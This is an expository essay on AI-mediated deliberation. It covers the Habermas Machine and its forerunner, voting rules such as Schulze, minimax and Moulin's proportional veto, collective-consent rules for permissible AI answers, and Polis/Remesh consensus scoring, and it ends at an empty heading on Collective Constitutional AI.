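The team first built a simpler system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to renationalize the railways. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, given that member's own opinion. Unlike the reward model in ordinary RLHF, it scored each candidate separately for each person.

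The system combined the members' predicted scores, u₁ to uₙ, into a single number,

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

and selected the candidate with the highest W. The parameter α sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied members. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula itself breaks down, W is the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores). As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score, which gives maximin. Suppose one candidate scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 with five members, and another scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3. The average favors the first by 5.0 to 4.6, the geometric mean favors the second by 4.5 to 4.2, and maximin favors the second by 3 to 1.

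Overall, the choice among these three functions made no reliable difference to how people rated the statements, and no function's statements scored highest on its own measure. The one clear exception was unexpected, because statements chosen for the highest average approval had higher minimum approval than statements chosen for the highest minimum. Bakker and colleagues suspect that maximizing the average already raised the approval of the least satisfied member, so the functions mostly favored similar statements.

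The reward model's training may also have contributed. The model learned from which of two statements a person preferred and, as with MaxMin-RLHF, such comparisons can't show whose approval is lowest. The system may therefore often have protected the wrong member, so the experiment is weak evidence that the choice of target doesn't matter.

In about half of the rounds, members started on opposite sides of the question. In 41% of those rounds, at least one statement won some agreement from every member.

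For some statements, the researchers secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from the model. Members whose opinions it had read agreed with the result more than the excluded members did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but the two groups rated its quality almost the same. The gap in agreement shows that the model was responding to particular opinions and not just writing agreeable prose. The similar quality ratings show a risk, because a text that ignores a dissenter can seem as well written as one that doesn't.

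### From written opinions to a final vote

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the two kinds of model but replaced the welfare function with an election. Groups usually had five members and discussed three questions in about an hour. Each question went through these steps:

1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
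2. The language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. The Schulze voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to give the group several statements to read.
5. The members rate and rank those statements, and the Schulze rule picks a winner from their actual rankings.
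6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system writes revised statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members rate and rank these too.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the winning revision.

The Habermas Machine uses predicted votes to choose which statements to show group members, who then vote to pick the winner. Members can criticize a statement but cannot submit their own for the vote.

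The later paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains two problems with welfare functions. These functions require the system to weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's, which is a questionable comparison, and they may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid the comparison by discarding the information about strength.

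### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Schulze rule picks the majority choice if there is one. It also produces a winner when majorities form a cycle and no statement beats all the others.

Suppose seven people rank statements D, E and F. Three rank them D, E, F; two rank them E, F, D; and two rank them F, D, E. Then D beats E by 5 votes to 2, E beats F by 5 to 2, and F beats D by 4 to 3. The rule counts indirect wins as well as direct ones, and a chain of wins is as strong as the number of votes behind its weakest step. D beats F indirectly, through E, with a strength of 5. F beats D directly with a strength of only 4, so D ranks above F. D also beats E with a strength of 5, while E beats D only through F, with a strength of 4, so D wins. In a three-way cycle like this one, the rule in effect ignores the narrowest majority.

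Tessler and colleagues chose the rule partly because it keeps near-copies from splitting the vote. Sixteen statements from one model are likely to include several with almost the same meaning. If members could vote only for their favorite, people who support the position those statements share might divide their votes among them and lose to a less popular position.

The Schulze method is still majoritarian. In the earlier case, where 51% of annotators ranked P over Q over R and 49% ranked Q over R over P, it would pick P even if the 49% found P intolerable. Borda count would pick the compromise, Q.

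### Comparison with human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these amateur mediators and offered them a generous bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's by a modest margin, 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

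A separate group of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues nonetheless list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages when they summarize their results. They may be referring to the narrower finding that raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

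The human mediators did not get to revise their statements after hearing critiques. In three other experiments, with 1,692 participants, group members preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favor a revision because they have put more work into it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the machine that was given the critiques with statements from one that wasn't. Participants ranked the statements from the version with the critiques higher.

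### Changes in agreement

Before and after the discussions, members rated how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so an 80–20 split counts as 60 points. This gap rose by about eight points on average in the same three experiments. In one of them, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

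Group agreement stayed the same when 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Opinions did converge in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be private mediation in general rather than anything specific to AI. The study doesn't show how the machine compares with an ordinary discussion, because the people who read each other's opinions couldn't reply.

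Members reported no change in their views in 60% of cases and a move toward the group's view in 30%. The majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%. That could reflect good arguments or a wish to conform. Groups shown more majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further toward the majority, which is some evidence that repetition alone was not responsible.

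They also ran a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary citizens who meet to discuss public policy. Its 200 members matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, and met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Unlike most such assemblies, it had no expert testimony. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and group agreement rose as it had in the earlier experiments.

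On five of the nine questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. Slanted statements from the machine could have caused such shifts, but the researchers found no significant link between the lean of the statements a group saw and the direction in which its views moved. These analyses were exploratory, and finding no link among 200 people doesn't rule out a small one.

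### The weight of minority opinions

Tessler and colleagues estimated how much the minority influenced each group statement. They used a language model to convert every text into 768 numbers, which they used to place the text on a line between a sentence rejecting the position and one affirming it. They treated each group statement's place on the line as a weighted average of the members' places, with weights that add up to 1. If two minority members are at 0, three majority members are at 1 and the statement is at 0.6, the minority has a total weight of 0.4, equal to its share of the group.

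Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. In a regression analysis, their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves toward the minority.

The 0.36 figure is an average, so minorities could have had a large influence in some groups and none in others. The measure is also rough. A member's place on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with the member's own rating of the position, and a statement can be near the middle of the line yet omit the one demand that the minority cares about.

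A randomly chosen example from the 2022 system, which selected statements by average approval, shows how a statement can include a dissenter's reasons but not their conclusion. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes and kills, another was content with the current limits, and the third wanted changes only in built-up areas. The statement called current limits appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement. It also proposed educating drivers about fuel efficiency and pollution, which addressed part of the first person's argument without lowering the limits.

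The Habermas Machine's voting rule does not guarantee the minority any influence. Any influence it has comes from the language model, which takes everyone's opinions and critiques as input, and from the majority's willingness to vote for a text that makes concessions. Most participants preferred the revised statements, so the majority probably gave up little by accepting the concessions. But the participants were paid volunteers, and their answers would not decide the questions they discussed. A majority with something to lose could vote for a statement with no concessions, and the Schulze rule would select it.

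The earlier steps can also disadvantage a minority. The researchers did not require the 16 candidates to cover the range of opinion in the group, so a minority's preferred text might not be among them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model, which predicts each member's vote, may also be less accurate for people who struggle to express their views or don't write in standard English.

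The same paper describes how 1,000 people could use the system. They would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. People could inspect the statements at every level. But a minority of 20%, spread evenly, would have only two members at each table. If every table's statement left out the minority's view, it would be missing from all later rounds.

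The aggregation step is easy to change. Tessler and colleagues note that a different rule could deliberately amplify minority voices. Other researchers have proposed replacing the Schulze method with a rule that lets minorities veto statements.

### Whether deliberation should aim at agreement

The system's critics object to its goal as well as its voting rule. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the design treats agreement as a necessary outcome, so a discussion that ends in irreconcilable positions counts as a failure. On this reading, the designers misunderstood Habermas, who thinks people must be open to agreement when they argue but doesn't expect them to reach it, and has called consensus "unattainable". On the same view, any result should also remain open to challenge.

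In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about the kind of agreement an "artificial intelligence generator of consensus" produces, and about its effect on people's autonomy. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe also says that for Habermas, consensus is a precondition of discussion, not its goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that by taking convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, the designers assumed democracy should aim at consensus.

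The researchers address the question of consensus in a 2026 paper, first presented in April 2025, that does not discuss Volpe or Palomo Hernández. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. A group statement could set out where members agree and disagree, which would give them an agenda for a later vote or negotiation. People might also accept a statement because the process was fair. The researchers present the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject.

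This answers part of the objection. The machine always returns a statement, but no step requires a minimum level of endorsement, so a group can finish without agreeing. Palomo Hernández overstates the case by claiming that the design excludes that outcome. However, the researchers trained the system to produce statements that people endorse, so a frank account of a disagreement would be selected only if members ranked it above a text that played the disagreement down. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that the statements in the experiments typically expressed shared values, using the words "We believe", and did not set out where members differed.

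Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's idea of fairness utilitarian. That term fits the 2022 system, which maximized average predicted approval. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so a more accurate criticism is that it lets a majority prevail however strongly the minority objects.

How much this matters depends on how people use the statements. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that such texts should serve as compasses that help a public understand itself, and should never produce binding decisions. They think no single "will of the people" exists for a machine to discover, only more or less reasonable representations of it. For example, a council that used a group statement to open a debate could correct its omissions, but the minority would have to live with them if the council adopted the statement as policy.

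### Participants who never argue with each other

Members of a Habermas Machine group never speak to one another. Palomo Hernández notes that they take part four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always in private, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. For Palomo Hernández, deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they should want by exchanging reasons in public, whereas the machine takes their preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

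The exchange is partly two-way, because members read a statement that draws on other people's reasons, and their own critiques change the next version. But they see those reasons only in the machine's wording and can't ask the people who gave them what they meant.

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues defended private mediation, arguing that people may speak more honestly when nobody in the group can judge them. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The researchers concede that the format does little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity, and say it is an open question whether a proposal can last without them. The answer probably depends on the task. Colleagues who need an agreed text for a policy document may lose little by working separately, but two communities trying to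 end a conflict also need to trust each other.

Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. The participants did not see any AI output, so experience might change their minds. But if the skeptics stay away, even a fair mediator will produce statements that leave out their views.

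### AI agents in place of participants

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which people don't have to be present. One of the researchers, Bakker, also worked on the earlier systems. On their public website, an AI agent interviews a user, then writes opinions on the user's behalf, proposes group statements and ranks the proposals. The Schulze rule again picks the winning statement.

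The researchers compared this procedure with nine others on ten discussions. Two AI judges assessed whether each statement represented the agents' users better than a baseline statement that a single model wrote directly from all the opinions. The Schulze winner scored highest, beating the baseline in 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other, though it offered few specifics. The gap between the judges suggests that the measure is unreliable. A Bradley–Terry tally of the same rankings scored almost as well, at 57% and 88%, so the choice of the Schulze rule probably made little difference. The scores also pool all the agents, so a statement could score well while badly misrepresenting a few of them.

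Minority views may disappear before any vote. Opinions that the agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity score 0.75) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.65). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Users can correct what an agent writes for them, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one.

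## The proportional veto: letting minorities rule out what they most oppose

The Habermas Machine's voting rule lets a bare majority choose a statement that everyone else rejects. Giving every member a veto would prevent this, but in a large group somebody would probably veto each statement. Voting theorists have worked out several rules between these extremes.

### Minimax approval voting and the power of one outlier

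Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007) proposed minimax approval voting in *A minimax procedure for electing committees*. They had committees in mind, but the candidates could also be points that a group might include in a joint statement. Each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the distance between a ballot and an outcome is the number of candidates on which they differ. The procedure chooses the outcome that minimizes the largest distance to any voter, whereas electing every candidate whom a majority approves minimizes the total distance to all voters. LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta, in *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting*, give fairness as the main motive, since a majority cannot guarantee itself a particular result under minimax.

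The drawback of minimax is that one person can decide the outcome. In an example from Brams and colleagues, 11 people vote on five points. Ten of them each approve a different set of three points, and the last approves none. Six people approve each point, so majority voting includes all five. That outcome differs from each of the first ten ballots by two points and from the last by five. An empty statement differs from each of the first ten by three points and from the last by none, and every other combination differs from at least one ballot by four or more. Minimax therefore selects the empty statement. Without the eleventh person, it would select all five points.

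Brams and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving less weight to ballots that are unlike the rest. In the example, the objector's ballot still has nine-tenths the weight of anyone else's, too small a reduction to change the result. They concede that it may be better to side with the large majority when the aggrieved voter is isolated. They also applied the weighted rule to a 2003 election in which 161 members of the Game Theory Society chose 12 council members from 24 candidates. The rule would have replaced four of the winners, one of them with the least popular candidate. It was more stable here than in the example, since removing the most extreme ballot, which approved all 24 candidates, would not have changed its outcome.

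Without such weights, one outlier can overrule almost any number of people. *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods* (Sivarajan, 2016) gives an example in which 1,000 voters each choose two of four candidates, A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1 and A2 get 998 people's votes, one person votes for A1 and B2, and one votes for B1 and B2. The last ballot is the exact opposite of the majority's, so minimax rejects the pair that 998 people chose, and three other pairs tie for first place. In very large electorates, every option may tie. If a million people each choose two of ten candidates, then for each of the 45 possible pairs, there is probably someone who opposes both members, so all 45 tie.

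Sivarajan addresses this by raising each distance to a power, such as 2 or 3, before adding them up. In another example with 1,000 voters, the two most popular candidates leave 35% of voters with neither of their choices, while squaring the distances selects a pair that leaves out only 2%. The exponent works much like the parameter α in the 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine, which set how much weight went to the least satisfied members. It reduces the problem of outliers, but it doesn't specify what a minority of a given size can prevent.

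### Moulin's proportional veto

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. Suppose n voters rank m options. A group T can block an option if all its members prefer the same set S of other options to it, and

|S|/m > 1 − |T|/n.

The options that no group can block form the **proportional veto core**.

With ten voters and ten statements, three voters can block a statement if all three prefer the same eight others to it, because 8/10 is more than 1 − 3/10. Seven would not be enough. Three voters who agree on the two worst statements can therefore rule out both. Two voters can rule out one statement, and a single voter can't rule out any. When there are as many voters as statements, a group's quota is one less than its size. If the quota equaled the group's size, ten voters with ten different least favorites could rule out everything.

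Suppose seven voters rank the ten statements from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and the other three rank them in reverse. The three can block statements 1 and 2, and the seven can block statements 5 to 10, so 3 and 4 survive. Majority rule would pick 1, and a rule that treated the two sides equally would pick 5 or 6. If nine voters faced a single dissenter, 1 and 2 would survive, so an outlier has little influence.

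The same test changes the result in the earlier case, where 51% ranked P over Q over R and 49% ranked Q over R over P. The Schulze rule picks P. Under the proportional veto, the 49% can block P because they all prefer two-thirds of the options to it, and a group that size needs to prefer more than 51% of them. All voters together can block R because they all prefer Q, which leaves only Q. If the split were 70% to 30%, the 30% could not block P, and P would be the only survivor.

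Whether a minority should have this power depends on the decision. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) discusses a similar split of 60 to 40. If the options are meeting times, the compromise is better because the majority's choice would leave the hall half empty. If they are candidates for president, the majority's choice has a stronger case because 60% of the public would constantly oppose the compromise candidate. A group statement is more like the meeting, since it is meant to say something nearly everyone can endorse.

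Members of a minority also have to agree on which alternatives are better. Three people may all dislike a statement, but if they prefer different alternatives to it, there may not be eight that all three prefer.

### Voting by veto and why something always survives

In 1978, Dennis Mueller described a simple veto procedure for cases with one more option than there are voters. Each voter in turn strikes out the remaining option they like least, and the last option left wins. Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with options a to e and four voters, who rank them, from best to worst, e-b-c-d-a, b-e-c-d-a, d-b-e-c-a and a-c-d-e-b. The first voter strikes out a, the second d, the third c and the fourth b, so e wins.

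A short counting argument shows that no group can block the winner. Suppose there are ten voters and 11 statements, and statement W is left at the end. To block W, three voters would all have to prefer the same eight statements to it. Each of the three struck out a statement they liked less than W, because W was still available when they chose. Those three statements and W make four that are not among the preferred eight. But only three of the 11 statements are outside the eight, so the three voters can't block W. The same reasoning applies to groups of any size, so there is always at least one option that no group can block.

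For other numbers of voters (n) and options (m), each voter gets m vetoes, and it takes n vetoes to eliminate an option. The last option eliminated wins. The order of voting can affect the winner, so Ianovski and Kondratev proposed "veto by consumption", in which everyone uses up their vetoes at the same time and speed. Moulin proved that if a group's veto power depends only on its size, giving groups more than this risks ruling out every option.

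The core often contains many options. Ianovski and Kondratev found that with ten voters, ten options and random rankings, it contained 71% of the options on average. The proportional veto removes the options that a group most opposes, and another rule has to choose among the rest.

*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) extends the veto to systems that show people a ranked list. Every statement has to appear somewhere on such a list, so a group's objection limits how high a statement can rank. Under the basic rule, three voters out of ten could keep the statement they all rank last out of the top seven places, and could keep the two statements they all rank lowest out of the top four. A stronger version limits how many of the statements a group opposes can appear near the top.

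### Unlimited AI-written statements

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so nobody can rank them all. In March 2026, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, solved this by measuring sets of statements by probability. Let μ(S) be the chance that the model's next statement belongs to the set S. A group T can block a statement if all its members prefer everything in S to it, and

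μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The tolerance ε makes blocking slightly harder. If ε is 0.05, a group with 30% of voters has to prefer more than 75% of what the model would write, instead of more than 70%. A statement's **critical ε** is the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it, so lower is better and zero is best.

Without a tolerance, voters may be able to block every statement. For example, if there is an endless series of statements and everyone prefers each one to the one before, all the voters together could block any statement in favor of the next. With a positive tolerance ε, statements that no group of voters can block always make up at least a share ε of the model's output.

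To find one, Chooi and colleagues draw a sample of statements from the model. They then repeatedly pick a random voter and remove that person's least favorite remaining statement, until one is left. The sample size has to grow roughly as 1/ε², but it doesn't depend on the size of the population.

They also proved that no method can work with substantially fewer statements or votes in the worst case. Suppose voters are evenly split between two statements, and the model writes one of them slightly more often. That statement should win, but identifying it is like detecting a slight bias in a coin. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed.

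Generating an acceptable statement is much easier than identifying one. With an ε of 0.1, a sample of 30 statements has at least a 95% chance of containing one. The formula for identifying one with the same confidence gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many votes. No one can pick their least favorite from thousands of texts, and replacing those votes with choices between two statements would take about 58 million comparisons. These are worst-case figures, and much smaller samples worked well in the simulations. A developer could also use predicted votes, as the Habermas Machine does, but the guarantee would then apply only to the predictions, which may differ from people's actual votes.

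The new rule differs most from Schulze when some statements are rare. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. The Schulze rule keeps near-copies from splitting the vote, so it in effect treats the 99 neutral statements as one, and the insult wins if even a slight majority prefers it. The minority prefers 99% of the statements to the insult, so under the proportional veto with no tolerance, it can block the insult if the minority makes up more than 1% of voters.

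### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the voting rules on six political topics. For each topic, a language model played 100 Americans with different backgrounds and opinions. It wrote a statement for each of them and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The researchers applied each rule to a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, then judged the winner against all 100 voters and statements.

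They also had a GPT model write new statements. In one version, they gave it only the topic. In another, they also gave it the 20 statements and the 20 voters' rankings, and in a third, they gave it the topic and descriptions of the voters. The table shows the average critical ε in percentage points.

| Method | Six topics, mixed voters | Abortion, mixed voters | Abortion, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
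| Veto by consumption | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda | 0.26 | 0.75 | not reported |
| Schulze | 0.47 | 1.08 | not reported |
| Plurality | 3.37 | 8.65 | not reported |
| GPT, given statements and rankings | 0.54 | 0.30 | 19.80 |
| GPT, given voter descriptions | 0.56 | 0.30 | 10.65 |
| GPT, given the topic only | 1.01 | 1.03 | 27.75 |
| Random statement | 1.80 | 6.09 | 17.51 |

Plurality, which picks the statement with the most first-place rankings, did worse than a random choice. A statement can win under plurality by being the favorite of a small group, even if everyone else finds it intolerable. Borda, which is known for favoring compromises, came second to the veto rule. The voting rules finished in the same order on data from real elections.

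The veto rule's first place is unsurprising, because the researchers scored every method by the standard that rule was designed to meet. Schulze's winners missed that standard by only about half a percentage point on average. The case for replacing Schulze therefore depends more on its rare but serious failures, such as the insult, than on these averages.

With mixed voters, GPT's statements did about as well as Schulze's winners, at least when GPT was given information about the voters. With an all-conservative electorate, they did much worse. On abortion, when GPT was given only the topic, its statements had an average critical ε of 27.75 points, worse than a random statement. A value that high could mean that 60% of voters all preferred the same 68% of statements to GPT's. Even with descriptions of the voters, GPT scored about 80 times worse than the veto rule. The statements a model writes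 to express common ground may suit a national average but fail a particular community.

Results from simulated voters are weak evidence about people. The same model wrote the statements and ranked them, so the statements and rankings may both vary less than real people's would.

### Collective consent: deciding what to allow

AI developers often have to decide which answers a model may give, not which single answer is best. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues call this problem **collective consent**. Their paper *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, published in September 2026, is the first formal study of it. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The resulting set can contain any number of options, including none.

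They give three reasons to exclude an option:

- Too few people approve of it.
- Allowing it would come at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better option exists.

A simple approval threshold, such as 50%, takes care of the first reason but can't distinguish scattered mild objections from the strong, shared objection of a minority. Moulin's core can protect such a minority, but it uses only rankings, so a group can also block an option that all its members find acceptable just because they like others more.

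The **Disapproval Veto Core** corrects this by adding a condition to Moulin's test that nobody in the blocking group approves of the answer. But the rule can let through answers that almost nobody approves of, because people who reject an answer may not form a group that can block it if they disagree about which answers are better.

The **Approval-Weighted Veto Core** solves this by comparing the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option, instead of with the whole electorate. If s people approve, a group T that disapproves can block the option when

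|T|/s > 1 − μ(S),

where μ(S) is now the share of options that everyone in T prefers to it. The rule also excludes any option that nobody approves.

With ten voters and ten options, suppose three people reject an answer and seven approve of it. The three have a blocking power of 3/7, or about 43%, so to block the answer they need to agree on six options they all prefer to it. Under the Disapproval Veto Core they would need eight. If six people reject the answer and four approve, the blocking power is 150%, and the answer fails even if those six people agree on nothing else. The rule therefore excludes everything that a majority rejects. A small minority has only slightly more power than under Moulin's rule. For example, ten people out of 100 can rule out about 11% of the options instead of 10%.

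For the third reason, Dong and colleagues add a test based on head-to-head comparisons. If everyone approves some options, the test excludes all the others. This is strict, because an answer that 99 of 100 people approve would fail if all 100 approved another.

They applied the rules to five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could flag answers as unacceptable. The others were 600 artificial elections, nine surveys about real political elections, 60 cases based on people's priorities for allocating kidneys, and 60 based on judgments about what self-driving cars should do in a crash.

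The simpler rules often failed. The Disapproval Veto Core allowed at least one option without majority approval in 52 of the 319 AI cases and in every political, kidney and self-driving case. A 50% approval threshold allowed an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both failures and still allowed about as many options as the 50% threshold.

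In 175 of the AI cases, everyone approved of at least one answer. Without the head-to-head test, the rules with a threshold or veto also allowed less popular answers in at least 132 of those cases. This is a fault if the developer wants the best answer, but a developer drawing up a list of permissible answers may have good reason to keep one that a few people dislike.

The definition of the Approval-Weighted Veto Core guarantees that it passes the first two tests, so the experiments are mainly useful for showing how often simpler rules fail on real judgments. They don't show whether people would consider the resulting boundaries fair.

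### Dependence on the sampled statements

Under the proportional veto, whether a group can block a statement depends on the group's size and on how often the model writes statements the group prefers. If the model in the earlier example wrote the insult 99% of the time, the minority would prefer only 1% of the model's statements to the insult, and would need to make up more than 99% of the voters to block it.

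Less extreme changes can also reverse a decision. Suppose 60% of voters prefer statement P and 40% prefer statement Q. If the model writes each statement half the time, P's supporters can block Q, because 50% is more than 1 − 60%. If the model writes Q 65% of the time, P's supporters can no longer block Q, but Q's supporters can block P, because 65% is more than 1 − 40%. Rewording the prompt could change the winner without any voter changing their mind. The Schulze rule would pick P in both cases.

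Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They suggest a model that has had only its initial training, which may be more politically moderate, or one trained specifically to be neutral. In their simulations, they instead generated each statement from the point of view of a random member of the population, so each group's share of the statements roughly matches its share of the population. But statements of individual opinion may include few compromises, and vetoing statements doesn't add any.

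### The cost to average satisfaction

Protecting minorities can also lower average satisfaction. To measure how much, *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) treats voters and options as points in space, where a greater distance means less satisfaction. The rule chooses a winner using only the voters' rankings. The paper measures the loss as the largest possible ratio between the voters' total distance to the winner and their total distance to the best option.

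They studied a family of rules in which each voter gives one point to each of their k favorite options and then casts k vetoes. A veto starts at the voter's lowest-ranked remaining option, eliminates options that have no points left, and takes a point from the first one that has any. With m options, the worst-case ratio is

2 × min(k + 1, m) − 1.

With ten options, the ratio is 3 when k is 1, which is the best that any rule can guarantee without using chance. When k is 4, any group with more than a quarter of the voters can exclude an option that all its members rank last, and the ratio is 9. When k is 10, the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core. Any group with more than a tenth of the voters can then exclude an option that all its members rank last, but the ratio is 19.

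An example with ten voters and ten options shows where 19 comes from. Nine voters are almost at option W and two units from every other option. The tenth is about one unit from every option and ranks W last by a tiny margin. The total distance is about 1 for W and 19 for every other option. The nine voters all prefer W, but they can block an option only if they all prefer more than a tenth of the options to it, and W is exactly a tenth. If each of the ten voters ranks a different option last, every option survives.

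W survives, however, so a good choice within the core would avoid the loss. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the surviving statement with the highest Borda score, which here is W. The worst-case figure is a reason not to pick a survivor at random, and it doesn't show that protecting minorities always causes such a large loss. But the ratio grows without limit as the number of options increases, so the worst-case loss has no upper bound when a model can write endless statements.

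A stronger veto also doesn't guarantee a better outcome for the worst-off individual. When Kizilkaya and Kempe measured only the distance to the most distant voter, the worst-case ratio was 3 for every value of k. The veto protects groups that agree on what they oppose, which is a different aim from maximin.

### Small groups

None of these researchers tested a veto rule on people who were deliberating with each other. In a Habermas Machine group of five, the veto's strength would depend on the number of statements. With 16 candidate statements, one member could rule out the three they liked least, and two who agreed could rule out six. In a final vote on four statements, one member could not rule out any, and two could rule out only a statement that both ranked last.

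A lone dissenter would therefore have a veto only at the stage where the system predicts people's rankings instead of asking for them. If the system predicted the dissenter's views badly, it could use their veto on the wrong statements. A trial would need to check whether dissenters endorse the final text more often under a veto rule, and whether the majority still accepts it.

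## Polis and Remesh: finding statements that opposing groups share

The veto rules use each person's ranking of the statements, but people can't realistically rank several hundred. On Polis and Remesh, two platforms for large online discussions, participants instead write short statements and mark whether they agree with a selection of other people's. Organizers can then look for statements that opposing groups accept.

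### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is open-source software that has informed public consultations on digital policy in Taiwan, according to Ovadya and Thorburn. Organizers usually begin with a few statements of their own. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement they see, and can add statements for others to vote on.

Polis identifies opposing groups from participants' votes. It first uses principal components analysis to reduce each person's voting record to two coordinates, which places people who vote alike close together on a map. A clustering algorithm called k-means then divides the map into groups. The groups therefore reflect people's opinions on the subject under discussion, regardless of their party, age or religion.

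The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis scores a statement. The chance that a random member of group g agrees with it is estimated as

p(g) = (agree votes in g + 1) / (all votes in g + 2).

Adding 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total keeps a handful of votes from counting for too much. Three agree votes out of three give an estimate of 0.80, while 30 out of 30 give 0.97. The statement's score is the product of these estimates across all groups.

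Every group has the same influence regardless of size, so a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against it. Suppose two groups agree with a statement at a rate of 0.95 and a third at 0.10. The score is 0.09, while a statement with a rate of 0.75 in all three groups scores 0.42. But this protection depends on the clustering. If the third group has 10 members and the algorithm merges it with a group of 90, the merged group's rate is about 0.87 and the score rises to 0.82, although nobody has changed their vote.

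Projects on Remesh have instead used max-min agreement, which is maximin applied to the groups' agreement rates. The two methods can disagree:

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Product | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| T | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The product ranks S above T because it depends on proportional differences. Group 1's agreement rate is 36% higher for S than for T, while group 2's is only 14% lower. Max-min agreement ranks T above S. The product gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, which was the intermediate setting in the 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine. If both groups have to sign the statement, T seems the better choice, since 40% of group 2 don't agree with S.

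The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. A statement with 85% agreement in every group scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five. A cutoff that is reasonable in one conversation may be far too strict in another, a problem that max-min agreement doesn't have.

### Collective Constitutional AI

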